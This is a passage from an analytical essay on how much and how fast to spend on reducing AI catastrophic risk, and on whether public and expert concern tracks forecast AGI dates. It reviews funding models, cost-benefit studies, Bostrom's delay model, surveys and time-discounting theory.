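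Spending at the high rates does not always help much. With a 2030 median, the best schedule improves the chance of success by 39% in the medium case but only 12% in the hard case, compared with spending a steady 4% a year. These are relative gains, so a 12% improvement on a 5% chance makes it 5.6%. For a hard problem with a 2050 median, the gain is under 2%, so a donor who got the rate wrong there would lose almost nothing.

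The recommended spending rates also depend on how fast the fund grows. Cook and Corlouer assumed growth of 20% a year, partly because the movement was attracting new donors, with growth falling towards 8.5% over the following decade. At 20% growth, a fund that spends 12% a year still gets larger. When they assumed slower growth, the best spending rate fell, though it stayed above what donors were spending.

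The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each estimate, "sometimes no more". He and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research the fund does not pay for, such as work at universities. The model also assumes that the fund's spending cannot delay AI and does not become more or less useful as the field matures. The table assumes no clear warning before AGI. If the fund had six months' notice, during which it could spend a tenth of its money, its expected success would be 36% higher.

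A month after publication, Cook reran the model with a range of values for nearly every input and allowed for some spending after a warning. The best fixed rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results come from few samples, but they are a better guide for someone unsure of the inputs than the 35% in the corner of the table. They still support spending faster than donors did in 2022.

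### What has changed since 2022

Both models date from 2022 or earlier, and one of their assumptions soon failed. Cook and Corlouer counted about $32 billion of wealth in the effective altruism movement, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, a few weeks after they published. Their main model assumed that the fund's money would grow smoothly, so it left out the risk that savings might vanish before anyone used them, which is a reason to spend sooner.

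Forecasts put advanced AI fewer years away than they did in 2022, mostly because time has passed. In October 2022 the median forecast on Metaculus was that AGI would arrive in 2040, 18 years away. Ord's present median for transformative AI is 2038, 12 years after he made the forecast. In the medium case, the best spending rate was 30% when the median was 8 years away and 12% when it was 18 years away, so the best rate for a funder who shares Ord's view would now be somewhere between the two. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 or 2028 has a shorter timeline than any in the table.

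Funders now give much more. Those on Manifund's list are expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, but nobody can say what share of their wealth this is. The new Anthropic and OpenAI fortunes that Smith described would total about $400 billion if both companies go public as planned. If 15% of that were eventually set aside for AI safety, the share Cook and Corlouer assumed for earlier donors, the fund would be $60 billion. Spending 12–30% of it each year would mean giving $7–18 billion annually. Most of those owners can't yet sell their shares and have made no such commitment, so donors may seem to give slowly relative to their wealth when they have little cash to give.

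### What a whole society should pay

A private fund has a fixed purpose and only has to decide when to spend. A government has to weigh safety against everything else its citizens want. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, approached this with the method that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. From what people will pay to avoid small risks, the agencies value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth

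0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

per person, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States (about $85,000). This is what people would pay in total, once, to remove the whole risk. Spread over 20 years, it comes to roughly 6% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year. Jones points out that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

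Spending can't remove the whole risk, so Jones built a model of how much risk each dollar removes. In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and society can avoid at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part, a second year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part that was left, and so on. He found that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and removes two-thirds of the avoidable risk, leaving a total risk of 0.67%.

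He then varied the assumptions one at a time. The best rate fell to 7.2% if a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the avoidable risk. It also fell to 12.5% if a year's GDP would remove four-fifths, because less money was then enough. It rose to 29.5% if society also valued a future generation as large as the present population. When he drew the inputs at random 10 million times, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2%, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of cases.

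A check with Jones's own numbers shows that these rates are too high. The baseline plan costs each American 1.58 years of output, or about $134,000. It cuts the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version of the model counts the effect of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. The table keeps Jones's other assumptions but counts the consumption lost in every year of spending.

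| Danger arrives in | Jones's result, 1% risk | Full cost, 1% risk | Full cost, 5% risk | Full cost, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 16.9% of GDP a year | nothing | 17% | 28% |
| 10 years | 15.8% | nothing | 8% | 16% |
| 20 years | 10.2% | nothing | 1.5% | 6% |

With the full cost, the model justifies no spending on a 1% risk ten years away. Spending becomes worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. In the survey that Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk from AI was higher than that, at 5% or 10% depending on the question. His conclusion that society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year therefore holds for people who accept those estimates, but not for those who think the risk is 1%.

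The correction also makes yearly spending depend more on the date. In Jones's version, bringing the danger forward from 20 years to 5 raises yearly spending by about two-thirds. With the full cost and a 10% risk, yearly spending rises almost fivefold. Total spending rises much less, from about 1.2 years of GDP to 1.4, so most of the yearly increase comes from spending a similar total in a quarter of the time. People also have more years of life to lose if the danger comes sooner.

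Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised other doubts in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. He noted that Covid deaths and the costs of preventing them were clear, while it is much less clear what spending on AI safety would buy. He thought climate change, on which the United States spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP, might be a better comparison. He also questioned whether society can choose its safety budget separately from its pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. In Jones's model, society decides only once, whereas a real society could adjust as it learned more about the danger.

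### The ordinary case for prevention

No government is close to spending a whole year's GDP on preventing catastrophes, so what the first few billion dollars would achieve matters more to a government. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, starts from a list of affordable measures. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying over the next decade in a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

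Their measures include better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over ten years and expect the measures to cut the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so a cut of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
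2. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit comes only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The measures pass the test even on these cautious assumptions. The benefit is over 20 times the cost on the assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable: a 0.5-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate. Americans alive today would gain about four-fifths of the years of life saved. Shulman and Thornley conclude that a government could justify spending far more on prevention without caring about distant generations, and that advocates should prefer this argument because voters would accept it.

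The weakest step is the claim that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine thousands of possible worlds and agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They call this a low bar, but the judgement covers three very different dangers together, so it doesn't show how much the AI measures contribute. In Jones's baseline model, $400 billion would cut the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth as much. Jones applies the same formula to every dollar, from the first to the trillionth, whereas Shulman and Thornley picked measures they thought were good value. Their approach suits a government deciding on its next few programmes.

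The date affects their calculation through the discount rate. If the same benefit came after 30 years instead of 10, it would be worth about $167 billion today at a 7% rate, and the measures would fail the test, but at 3% it would be worth about $520 billion, and they would pass. Their calculation also spreads the danger evenly over a century, which probably understates the near-term risk. It uses Ord's older estimate of an even chance of AGI by 2120, with a one in five chance of catastrophe if AGI came. If there is now an even chance of AGI by 2038, and the chance of catastrophe given AGI is unchanged, the 10% risk they spread over a hundred years falls within the next twelve.

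### Counting the deaths during a delay

Slowing AI down is another way to improve safety, but people may die during the delay whom AI could have saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day. He thinks a safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and ageing. On this view, developing it is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than Russian roulette, because people who refuse the operation will die anyway.

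His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years in expectation if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

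Waiting may be better than either option, because safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a year's delay cuts it by 2 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die of other causes during that year, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of surviving the launch, so the loss from waiting is also about 2 points. Waiting is then only just worthwhile. If the risk is 50%, the first year's delay cuts it by 5 points and the loss is only 1.25, so a long wait makes sense. The table lists some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

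| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, and to slow down after a year or so. He therefore favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%. If people could choose the date, the best plan would be to have AGI immediately and pause for 16 months. He doesn't recommend a particular policy, and he lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again, or it might drive the work into military projects.

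The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Most of the other criticism concerns Bostrom's choice to count only the length and quality of existing people's lives in his models. In an online discussion of the paper, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that those people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

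Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies and did not claim it was the whole truth. He had examined the interests of future generations in earlier papers and accepts that, from their point of view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. One reader defended the narrower view as closer to how people behave, since birth rates are falling and politics is mostly about the living.

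But the narrow view has consequences few people would accept. Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the share of people who would die, instead of the chance that everyone does. The simplest model would then justify killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. This result depends far more on leaving out future generations and people's other values than on any forecast about AI.

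Even someone who accepts Bostrom's case for haste has a strong reason to pay for safety research. If the risk starts at 50%, research that cuts it by half each year, rather than by a tenth, shortens the best delay from 9.4 years to 3.9. At today's death rate, about 340 million people die in the five and a half years saved.

### Actual spending

Recent spending is easiest to track in philanthropy. Manifund reports that the grantmaker Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, and that Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants to 89 organisations in 2025. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, about 86% of the money was for AI, or around $30 million. The table compares the totals for Manifund's 13 funders with other yearly sums, assuming a US GDP of $28 trillion.

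| Yearly spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 13 AI safety funders, 2025 | $0.57 billion | 0.002% |
| 13 AI safety funders, 2026 (expected) | $1.85 billion | 0.007% |
| AI measures proposed by Shulman and Thornley | up to $1 billion | 0.004% |
| All their measures | up to $40 billion | 0.14% |
| US climate spending, from Lashkari | $170–340 billion | 0.6–1.2% |
| Jones's model, full cost, 5% risk in ten years | $2.3 trillion | 8% |

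The funders' totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and most of what governments spend. They also include some money for other risks and some money that is not American. Adjusting for these differences would not close the gap of more than a thousandfold between the 2026 total and the last row.

Philanthropists already spend more than Shulman and Thornley proposed for AI. But Shulman and Thornley's figure was a rough upper limit on the cost of the research they listed, and they did not claim it was the best amount to spend. On their most cautious assumptions, this year's $1.85 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in 350,000. Christiano estimates that his own research programme would lower takeover risk from 20% to 19.6%. That reduction is more than a thousand times larger, so the money would be well spent even if he is far too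 optimistic.

It is harder to know how much more money the field could use. None of the models of what society should pay includes a limit on this, though Forethought expects that the field could use well below tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. Researchers take years to train, so a government that wants to spend ten times as much in 2030, and spend it well, has to start paying for their training now.

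## Checking whether concern follows the forecast date

The forecast date affects when to start a measure, how to divide effort and how fast to spend money. People's concern may not follow the date so closely. It could drop to almost nothing beyond some horizon (a cut-off), or hardly change when the date moves (a flat response). Experiments and surveys give some evidence on which of these happens, although few were designed to test this.

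### What a fair test needs

The simplest test is to describe the same danger to several randomly chosen groups, changing only the date, and compare their responses. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes an experiment in which more than 10,000 people read different accounts of AI. They were more concerned about job loss, bias and disinformation than about future threats to humanity, though accounts of future catastrophe did raise concern. This result would fit a cut-off, but it would fit equally well if people thought disinformation was certain and extinction unlikely, because the harms differed in kind and probability as well as in date.

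The comparison also depends on whether readers believe the forecasts. Suppose a forecast for 2030 raises worry by 10 points among those who believe it, and a forecast for 2060 raises it by 5. If half the readers of the first forecast believe it and the rest ignore it, and everyone who reads the second believes it, average worry rises by 5 points in both groups. The date then seems to have no effect, even though everyone who believed a forecast took its date into account.

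Researchers should measure both worry and support for action, since people can worry more without wanting anything done. But someone who wants the government to pay an income to workers who lose their jobs to AI can reasonably give the same answer whether the losses come in 2030 or 2060. To measure urgency, researchers have to ask whether to act now or what would be lost by waiting.

Finally, the dates must be far enough apart to distinguish the two errors. If people ignore anything more than 20 years away, those who hear "2 years" and "6 years" should respond alike, and those who hear "36 years" should respond much less. If the date doesn't affect their response, all three groups should respond alike.

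### Telling people that AI will take jobs in 2026, 2030 or 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon (University of California, Merced) and Baobao Zhang (Syracuse University) came close to this design in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in jobs including software engineer, legal clerk, teacher and nurse. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group saw no date.

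Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and rated how much they worried about job loss. They also said whether they supported measures such as limits on automation, more money for retraining and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

Shorter timelines did not generally increase concern about job loss or support for any of these three policies. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that saw a date, taken together, were more concerned about unemployment from technology than the fourth group, but no more supportive of the policies. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss.

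That is evidence against a cut-off, which would have produced the most worry about 2026 and 2030 and the least about 2060. Even if people had different horizons, average worry should still have fallen as the date moved further away.

The evidence for a flat response is weaker than it looks. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than a forecast of imminent disruption. Participants' ages give this some support. Anyone over 30 at the time of the survey will be at least 66 in 2060, so most participants had little reason to fear for their own jobs that late. Reading the forecasts also hardly changed participants' estimates of when job losses would come. If people who read "2026" still expected automation decades later, they had no reason to worry more. In that case the experiment shows that people resist forecasts, not that they ignore dates they accept. The researchers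 did not test how credible each forecast seemed, so they can't separate these explanations.

They could also have missed a small effect. With about 610 people in each group, comparing two groups would usually detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary.) If answers on a ten-point scale had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, this would be 0.4 points.

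The result may not apply to catastrophic risks. Jobs can disappear gradually, and a government can set up retraining after the first losses, so people may reasonably wait. But a loss of control over AI might leave no time to respond. An experiment about catastrophe would also need questions about different measures, such as safety research or limits on AI development.

### Making a distant risk feel close

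A date may be too abstract to affect people much. Psychologists, including many who study climate change, use the term "psychological distance" for how remote something feels in time, place, social connection or likelihood. Menon and Zhang note that in earlier research, making people feel closer to a risk did not necessarily increase their support for policies against it.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reports two experiments that had more success. The researchers built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life as if a particular event had happened. Users describe their circumstances, and the system writes an opening, predicts how the event would affect them and suggests words as they type. In the first experiment, participants spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist, caused by cuts to training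 grants. In the second, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared them with people who read a ready-made story about the same policy issue and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

| Increase, in standard deviations | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
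| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The exercise made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but it raised support for satellite security far more than support for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security is less politically divisive. Familiarity also mattered, as the exercise had almost no effect on support among people who already knew something about science funding. The questions may also explain part of the difference between the experiments, because the researchers replaced two policy questions with seven that were more sensitive for the second experiment.

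Neither experiment varied a date or concerned the dangers of advanced AI, so they support neither a cut-off nor a flat response. They show that a risk can start to feel more pressing even when people have learned nothing new about when it will arrive or how long preparation takes. The gain in support for satellite security was more than three times the smallest effect that Menon and Zhang could usually have detected. People's policy views can therefore change quickly, at least on an unfamiliar subject, even if a date alone does little to change them.

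Arguments may also raise concern without a new forecast date. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk based on Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so the figures are weak evidence about the wider public. The median estimates are also of the probability of a catastrophe, which people can revise without changing when they expect it.

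### What AI researchers wanted as their forecasts changed

Surveys of AI researchers allow a different test of whether concern follows the forecast date, because the researchers gave the dates themselves and their collective forecast moved over the years. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023, included a question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with how much it does now. The figures in the table come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. "Human-level AI" here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

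| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Years until then | 45 | 38 | 24 |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Years until then | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Share wanting safety research to have more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Number who answered that question | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who wanted more safety research rose by 19 points, while the median forecast date moved by only a year. In 2023, the date came forward by 13 years, but the share rose by just 2 points. This pattern would make sense if concern didn't depend on the date and something else caused the earlier rise. The small change in 2023 would also make sense if concern rose only when the date was less than 20 years away, because the median date was still 24 years away.

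One of several other explanations is that the time remaining matters more than the calendar year. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), an early report on the second round, reported that the expected wait for human-level AI had shortened by about eight years since 2016, although the forecast date had barely changed. That could account for some of the rise in concern. But the wait fell by another 14 years between 2022 and 2023 with almost no further rise in concern, so the time remaining can't explain the whole pattern.

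The wording of the question is a better explanation. Researchers said whether safety research should have more priority than it had at the time. By October 2023, ChatGPT was out, many well-known researchers had signed public letters about AI's dangers, and governments were beginning to discuss regulation. If society already gave safety more priority than in 2022, a researcher who gave the same answer in both years was asking for more effort in 2023.

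Researchers had also become less pessimistic. In 2022, they gave an average chance of 14% that human-level AI would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. In 2023, the average was 9%, although the median stayed at 5%. If the danger is now closer but less likely, it may deserve about the same concern as before.

Allowing for sampling error, the true change from 2022 to 2023 could be anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 8. The share also combines people who felt more and less strongly. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 36% wanted "more" priority for safety research and 34% wanted "much more". If some people moved from the first answer to the second, the total would not change.

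A change in who took part is a less likely explanation. The 2023 survey covered authors from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that the old and new groups had similar opinions.

It is also unclear how firmly researchers believed their own dates. In 2023, half of them were asked for the years by which human-level AI would reach given probabilities, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The other half were asked for the probability by fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Adamczewski calculated a median of 2073 instead of 2047 after also including the answers about automating every occupation and using a different method of averaging. The wording was the same in 2022 and 2023, so it doesn't explain why the date moved. But people whose answers depend this much on the question may not use any particular date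 when they decide how much safety research they want.

A stronger test would follow the same people over time. It could show whether those who bring their dates forward are the ones who start to want more safety research, which totals for the whole field can't show. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* followed only 49 researchers this way, too few to rule out chance as the reason their median date moved. A newer survey round would also help, especially because forecasts have moved so much since 2023. AI Impacts ran one in 2024, but its *FAQ* still lists the results as "coming soon".

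So far, the surveys weakly support a flat response. They do not show a cut-off, because the median forecast, at 24 years, stayed above the 20-year line. The earlier part of the forecast was much nearer, and it matters more to anyone planning a measure that takes a few years. By 2023, researchers gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within four years. By those figures, a five-year measure begun that year had more than a 10% chance of being too late.

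### Researchers who think AGI is too far away

Other questions give more direct evidence about a cut-off. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts presented Russell's argument that a highly capable AI might do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But 31% thought working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, while 39% thought it equally valuable and 30% less valuable.

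Many researchers therefore distinguish importance from urgency. Some may have applied a cut-off, putting the problem aside because human-level AI was decades away. Others may have agreed with Ng that nobody could yet do useful work on it, or thought that other AI problems were just as pressing. The answers do not show which reason they had.

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and 42% agreed that it "is too far away to be worth worrying about". Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that AI could cause before it reaches that level, for example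 by helping someone make a biological weapon.

This is the clearest evidence for a cut-off among experts, but agreeing with the statement isn't necessarily a mistake. Some of those who agreed may have allowed for the time preparations take, while others may have considered only the date.

Doubts about the danger itself may also explain some of the answers, since agreement was strongly related to people's other beliefs about AI. Safety researchers mostly disagreed, averaging 1.86 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.18 for academics and 2.93 for people in industry. Only 27% of all respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI. For some respondents, "too far away" may have been one of several reasons for thinking AI was not dangerous.

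Field also tested whether reading could change people's opinions. One group read an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future, and another read an ordinary news article that did not mention AGI. Opinions changed little in either group. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, split among four readings, so it could have detected only a very large difference. About 10% of those invited took part, and the sample included only a handful of safety researchers.

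*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger survey, with answers from 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024. Only 3% named existential risk when asked what one thing about AI worried them most. Malicious use came first (about 11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Another 4% named alignment and control.

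These answers could come from a cut-off, since the most common worries concern harms that are already happening. But respondents could give only one worry, and someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues did not vary the date of any harm, so their survey can't be used to separate the effect of dates from the effect of probability. AI Impacts also criticises the survey's low participation. About 4% of the people invited gave answers that were analysed, compared with 15% for AI Impacts' own 2023 survey.

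### What the public expects and fears

Most of the public may have no date in mind for a forecast to change. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza asked 1,026 Swedish adults between June and October 2024 whether AI would lead to various developments and, if so, when. Only 28% thought computers or robots would ever do every type of job as well as people, and they mostly expected this to take more than 20 years. By contrast, 83% expected major medical breakthroughs, typically within 6 to 10 years.

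For most of these people, a forecast of human-level AI in 2030 would contradict their view that it will never happen. They would have to change their minds about whether it is possible before the date could matter. This makes Menon and Zhang's suggestion about credibility more plausible, although their participants were American. People's expectations may also be somewhat unsettled, since more Swedes (34%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected machines to match people at every job. Fors Connolly and colleagues did not measure worry or support for policies, so their survey supports neither a cut-off nor a flat response.

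American polls show concern about AI rising over a period when forecast dates for AGI moved much closer. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* found that in 2023, 49% of US respondents thought AI was developing too fast and 2.5% thought it was developing too slowly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported 64% and 8% in October 2026. Grace and colleagues note that the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

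The 15-point rise is slight evidence against a completely flat response, but it doesn't show that people were following the forecasts. People had also spent three years using AI and hearing about its effects. In 2023, 19% of respondents were unsure about the pace, so part of the change may come from people forming an opinion for the first time. Someone can also think AI is developing too fast because of its effects on schools or jobs, whatever they expect from more advanced systems.

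Polls about human survival look steadier. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of US voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Our World in Data reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* that 73% of respondents in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The similar figures don't establish that concern stayed flat, because the pollsters asked about different things and people who were already concerned in 2023 may have become more so.

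None of these polls measured urgency as the loss from waiting. A yearly poll of the same people could come closer by asking when they expect AI that could escape human control, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and whether the government should pay for protection now or in five years. If their expected date moved earlier while their estimate of the risk stayed the same, their answers about when to pay would show whether the date mattered to them.

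## What time discounting explains and what it does not

People usually give a cost or benefit less weight the later it comes, which economists call time discounting. Discounting explains why a danger 5 years away weighs more than one 30 years away, and one form of it helps to explain why people put off paying for protection. But none of the standard discounting curves has a cut-off, so discounting alone does not explain why the nearer danger seems pressing and the later one does not. All of the curves also imply that a large change in a forecast date should change people's concern.

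### Three discounting curves

An exponential curve takes off the same percentage every year. At a yearly discount rate *r*, an outcome of value *A* that comes after *D* years is worth

value now = *A* / (1 + *r*)^*D*

A hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. A larger *k* means more impatience:

value now = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

A quasi-hyperbolic curve is an exponential curve with one extra reduction, β, for everything later than now:

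value now = β × *A* / (1 + *r*)^*D*, for any *D* above zero

An immediate outcome keeps its full value. If β is 0.75, any later outcome loses a quarter of its value for being delayed at all, and then declines at the usual yearly rate. The gap between β and 1 measures present bias.

| | Exponential, 3% a year | Hyperbolic, *k* = 0.1 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.75, 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a harm 5 years away | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
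| Weight of a harm 30 years away | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Nearer harm compared with later | 2.1 times | 2.7 times | 2.1 times |
| Gain in weight if the date moves from 30 years to 25 | 16% | 14% | 16% |
| Gain in weight if the date moves from 10 years to 5 | 16% | 33% | 16% |

All three curves give the nearer harm two to three times the weight of the later one, so the later harm still carries substantial weight. Present bias does not change this ratio, because both harms are in the future and β reduces them by the same factor.

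Greater impatience has a limited effect on a hyperbolic curve. However large *k* is, a harm 5 years away never weighs more than six times as much as the same harm 30 years away, because the ratio of the weights can't exceed the ratio of the delays. A high constant rate could make the later harm negligible. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that puts the average rate in experiments with individuals at about 33% a year, compared with around 5% in models of whole economies. At 33%, the nearer harm would weigh more than a thousand times as much. But the later harm's weight would also be very sensitive to the forecast, since moving the date from 30 years to 25 would quadruple it. Applying a rate measured over short delays to three decades is also risky, because people's choices show less impatience per year as delays get longer.

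The hyperbolic curve partly supports the idea that people react weakly to distant forecasts. If the date of a danger moves from 50 years away to 45, its weight rises by only 9%, which a survey could easily miss. Larger revisions should still be visible. When the average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years to 5, the weight of a danger arriving with AGI should have quadrupled. Discounting also does not fit the experiment by Menon and Zhang, in which only the 2060 forecast clearly raised worry about jobs. On this curve, job losses in 2026 would have weighed almost four times as much as losses in 2060.

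### How present bias delays a payment

Present bias affects choices between a cost now and a benefit later. Suppose a safety measure costs 70 units, has to start five years before a danger, and prevents harm worth 100. At 3% a year, the benefit is worth 86 on the starting date, so the measure is worth buying. A person with a β of 0.75 agrees when the payment is still a year away, because β reduces both the cost, which feels like 51, and the benefit, which feels like 63. When the payment falls due, the cost feels like the full 70 and the benefit like only 65, so the person backs out.

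A hyperbolic curve with *k* = 0.1 gives the same result if the person makes the plan two years ahead. This reversal never happens on an exponential curve, because both values change by the same proportion as time passes. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, a review of the research, cites the psychologist George Ainslie and the economist David Laibson among those who used such reversals to explain why people abandon long-term plans for something immediate.

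The arithmetic is the same for a danger 5 years away, with the payment due today, as for one 30 years away, with the payment due in 25 years. Present bias can therefore explain why people keep postponing costly action on both, but not why they would ignore only the later one. If anything, a present-biased person should find it easier to promise a payment for 2051 than to make one now.

*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, by Cheung, Tymula and Wang, combined 86 studies and estimated β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. The estimate for money is corrected for researchers' tendency to publish more striking results. Present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for things people consume. In the example above, a person with no present bias would pay up to 86 units for the measure, one with the average bias for money would pay up to 81, and one with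 the average bias for other rewards would pay up to 65. So when only money is at stake, present bias changes the decision only if costs and benefits were already close.

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) examines 220 estimates of present bias from experiments in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. The estimates show present bias on average, but they differ widely between studies, and there is some over-reporting of present bias.

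These averages may be too low for some decisions about AI. Reddinger (2025) had people divide 30 to 50 minutes of work between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was about to start. Present bias was far greater when the consequence of the choice was certain as well as immediate. A company that delays a product for safety testing bears an immediate and certain cost for a benefit that may never come.

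### Discounting or difficult arithmetic

Economists have usually attributed the hyperbolic pattern to people's preferences. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) argue that most of it comes from the difficulty of the calculation. In the usual experiment, people say what sum today would be as good as, for example, $50 in 12 months. The researchers also asked people to value an immediate payment of $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4% each time. That payment is worth about $31, so any other answer is a mistake.

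People made the same pattern of mistakes. They valued the money too low after a few rounds of shrinking and too high after many, as if they were impatient over short delays and patient over long ones. Impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year in the version with real delays and by 4.8 points in the version without them, 86% as much, even though nobody had to wait. People who made larger errors in one version tended to give similar answers in the other.

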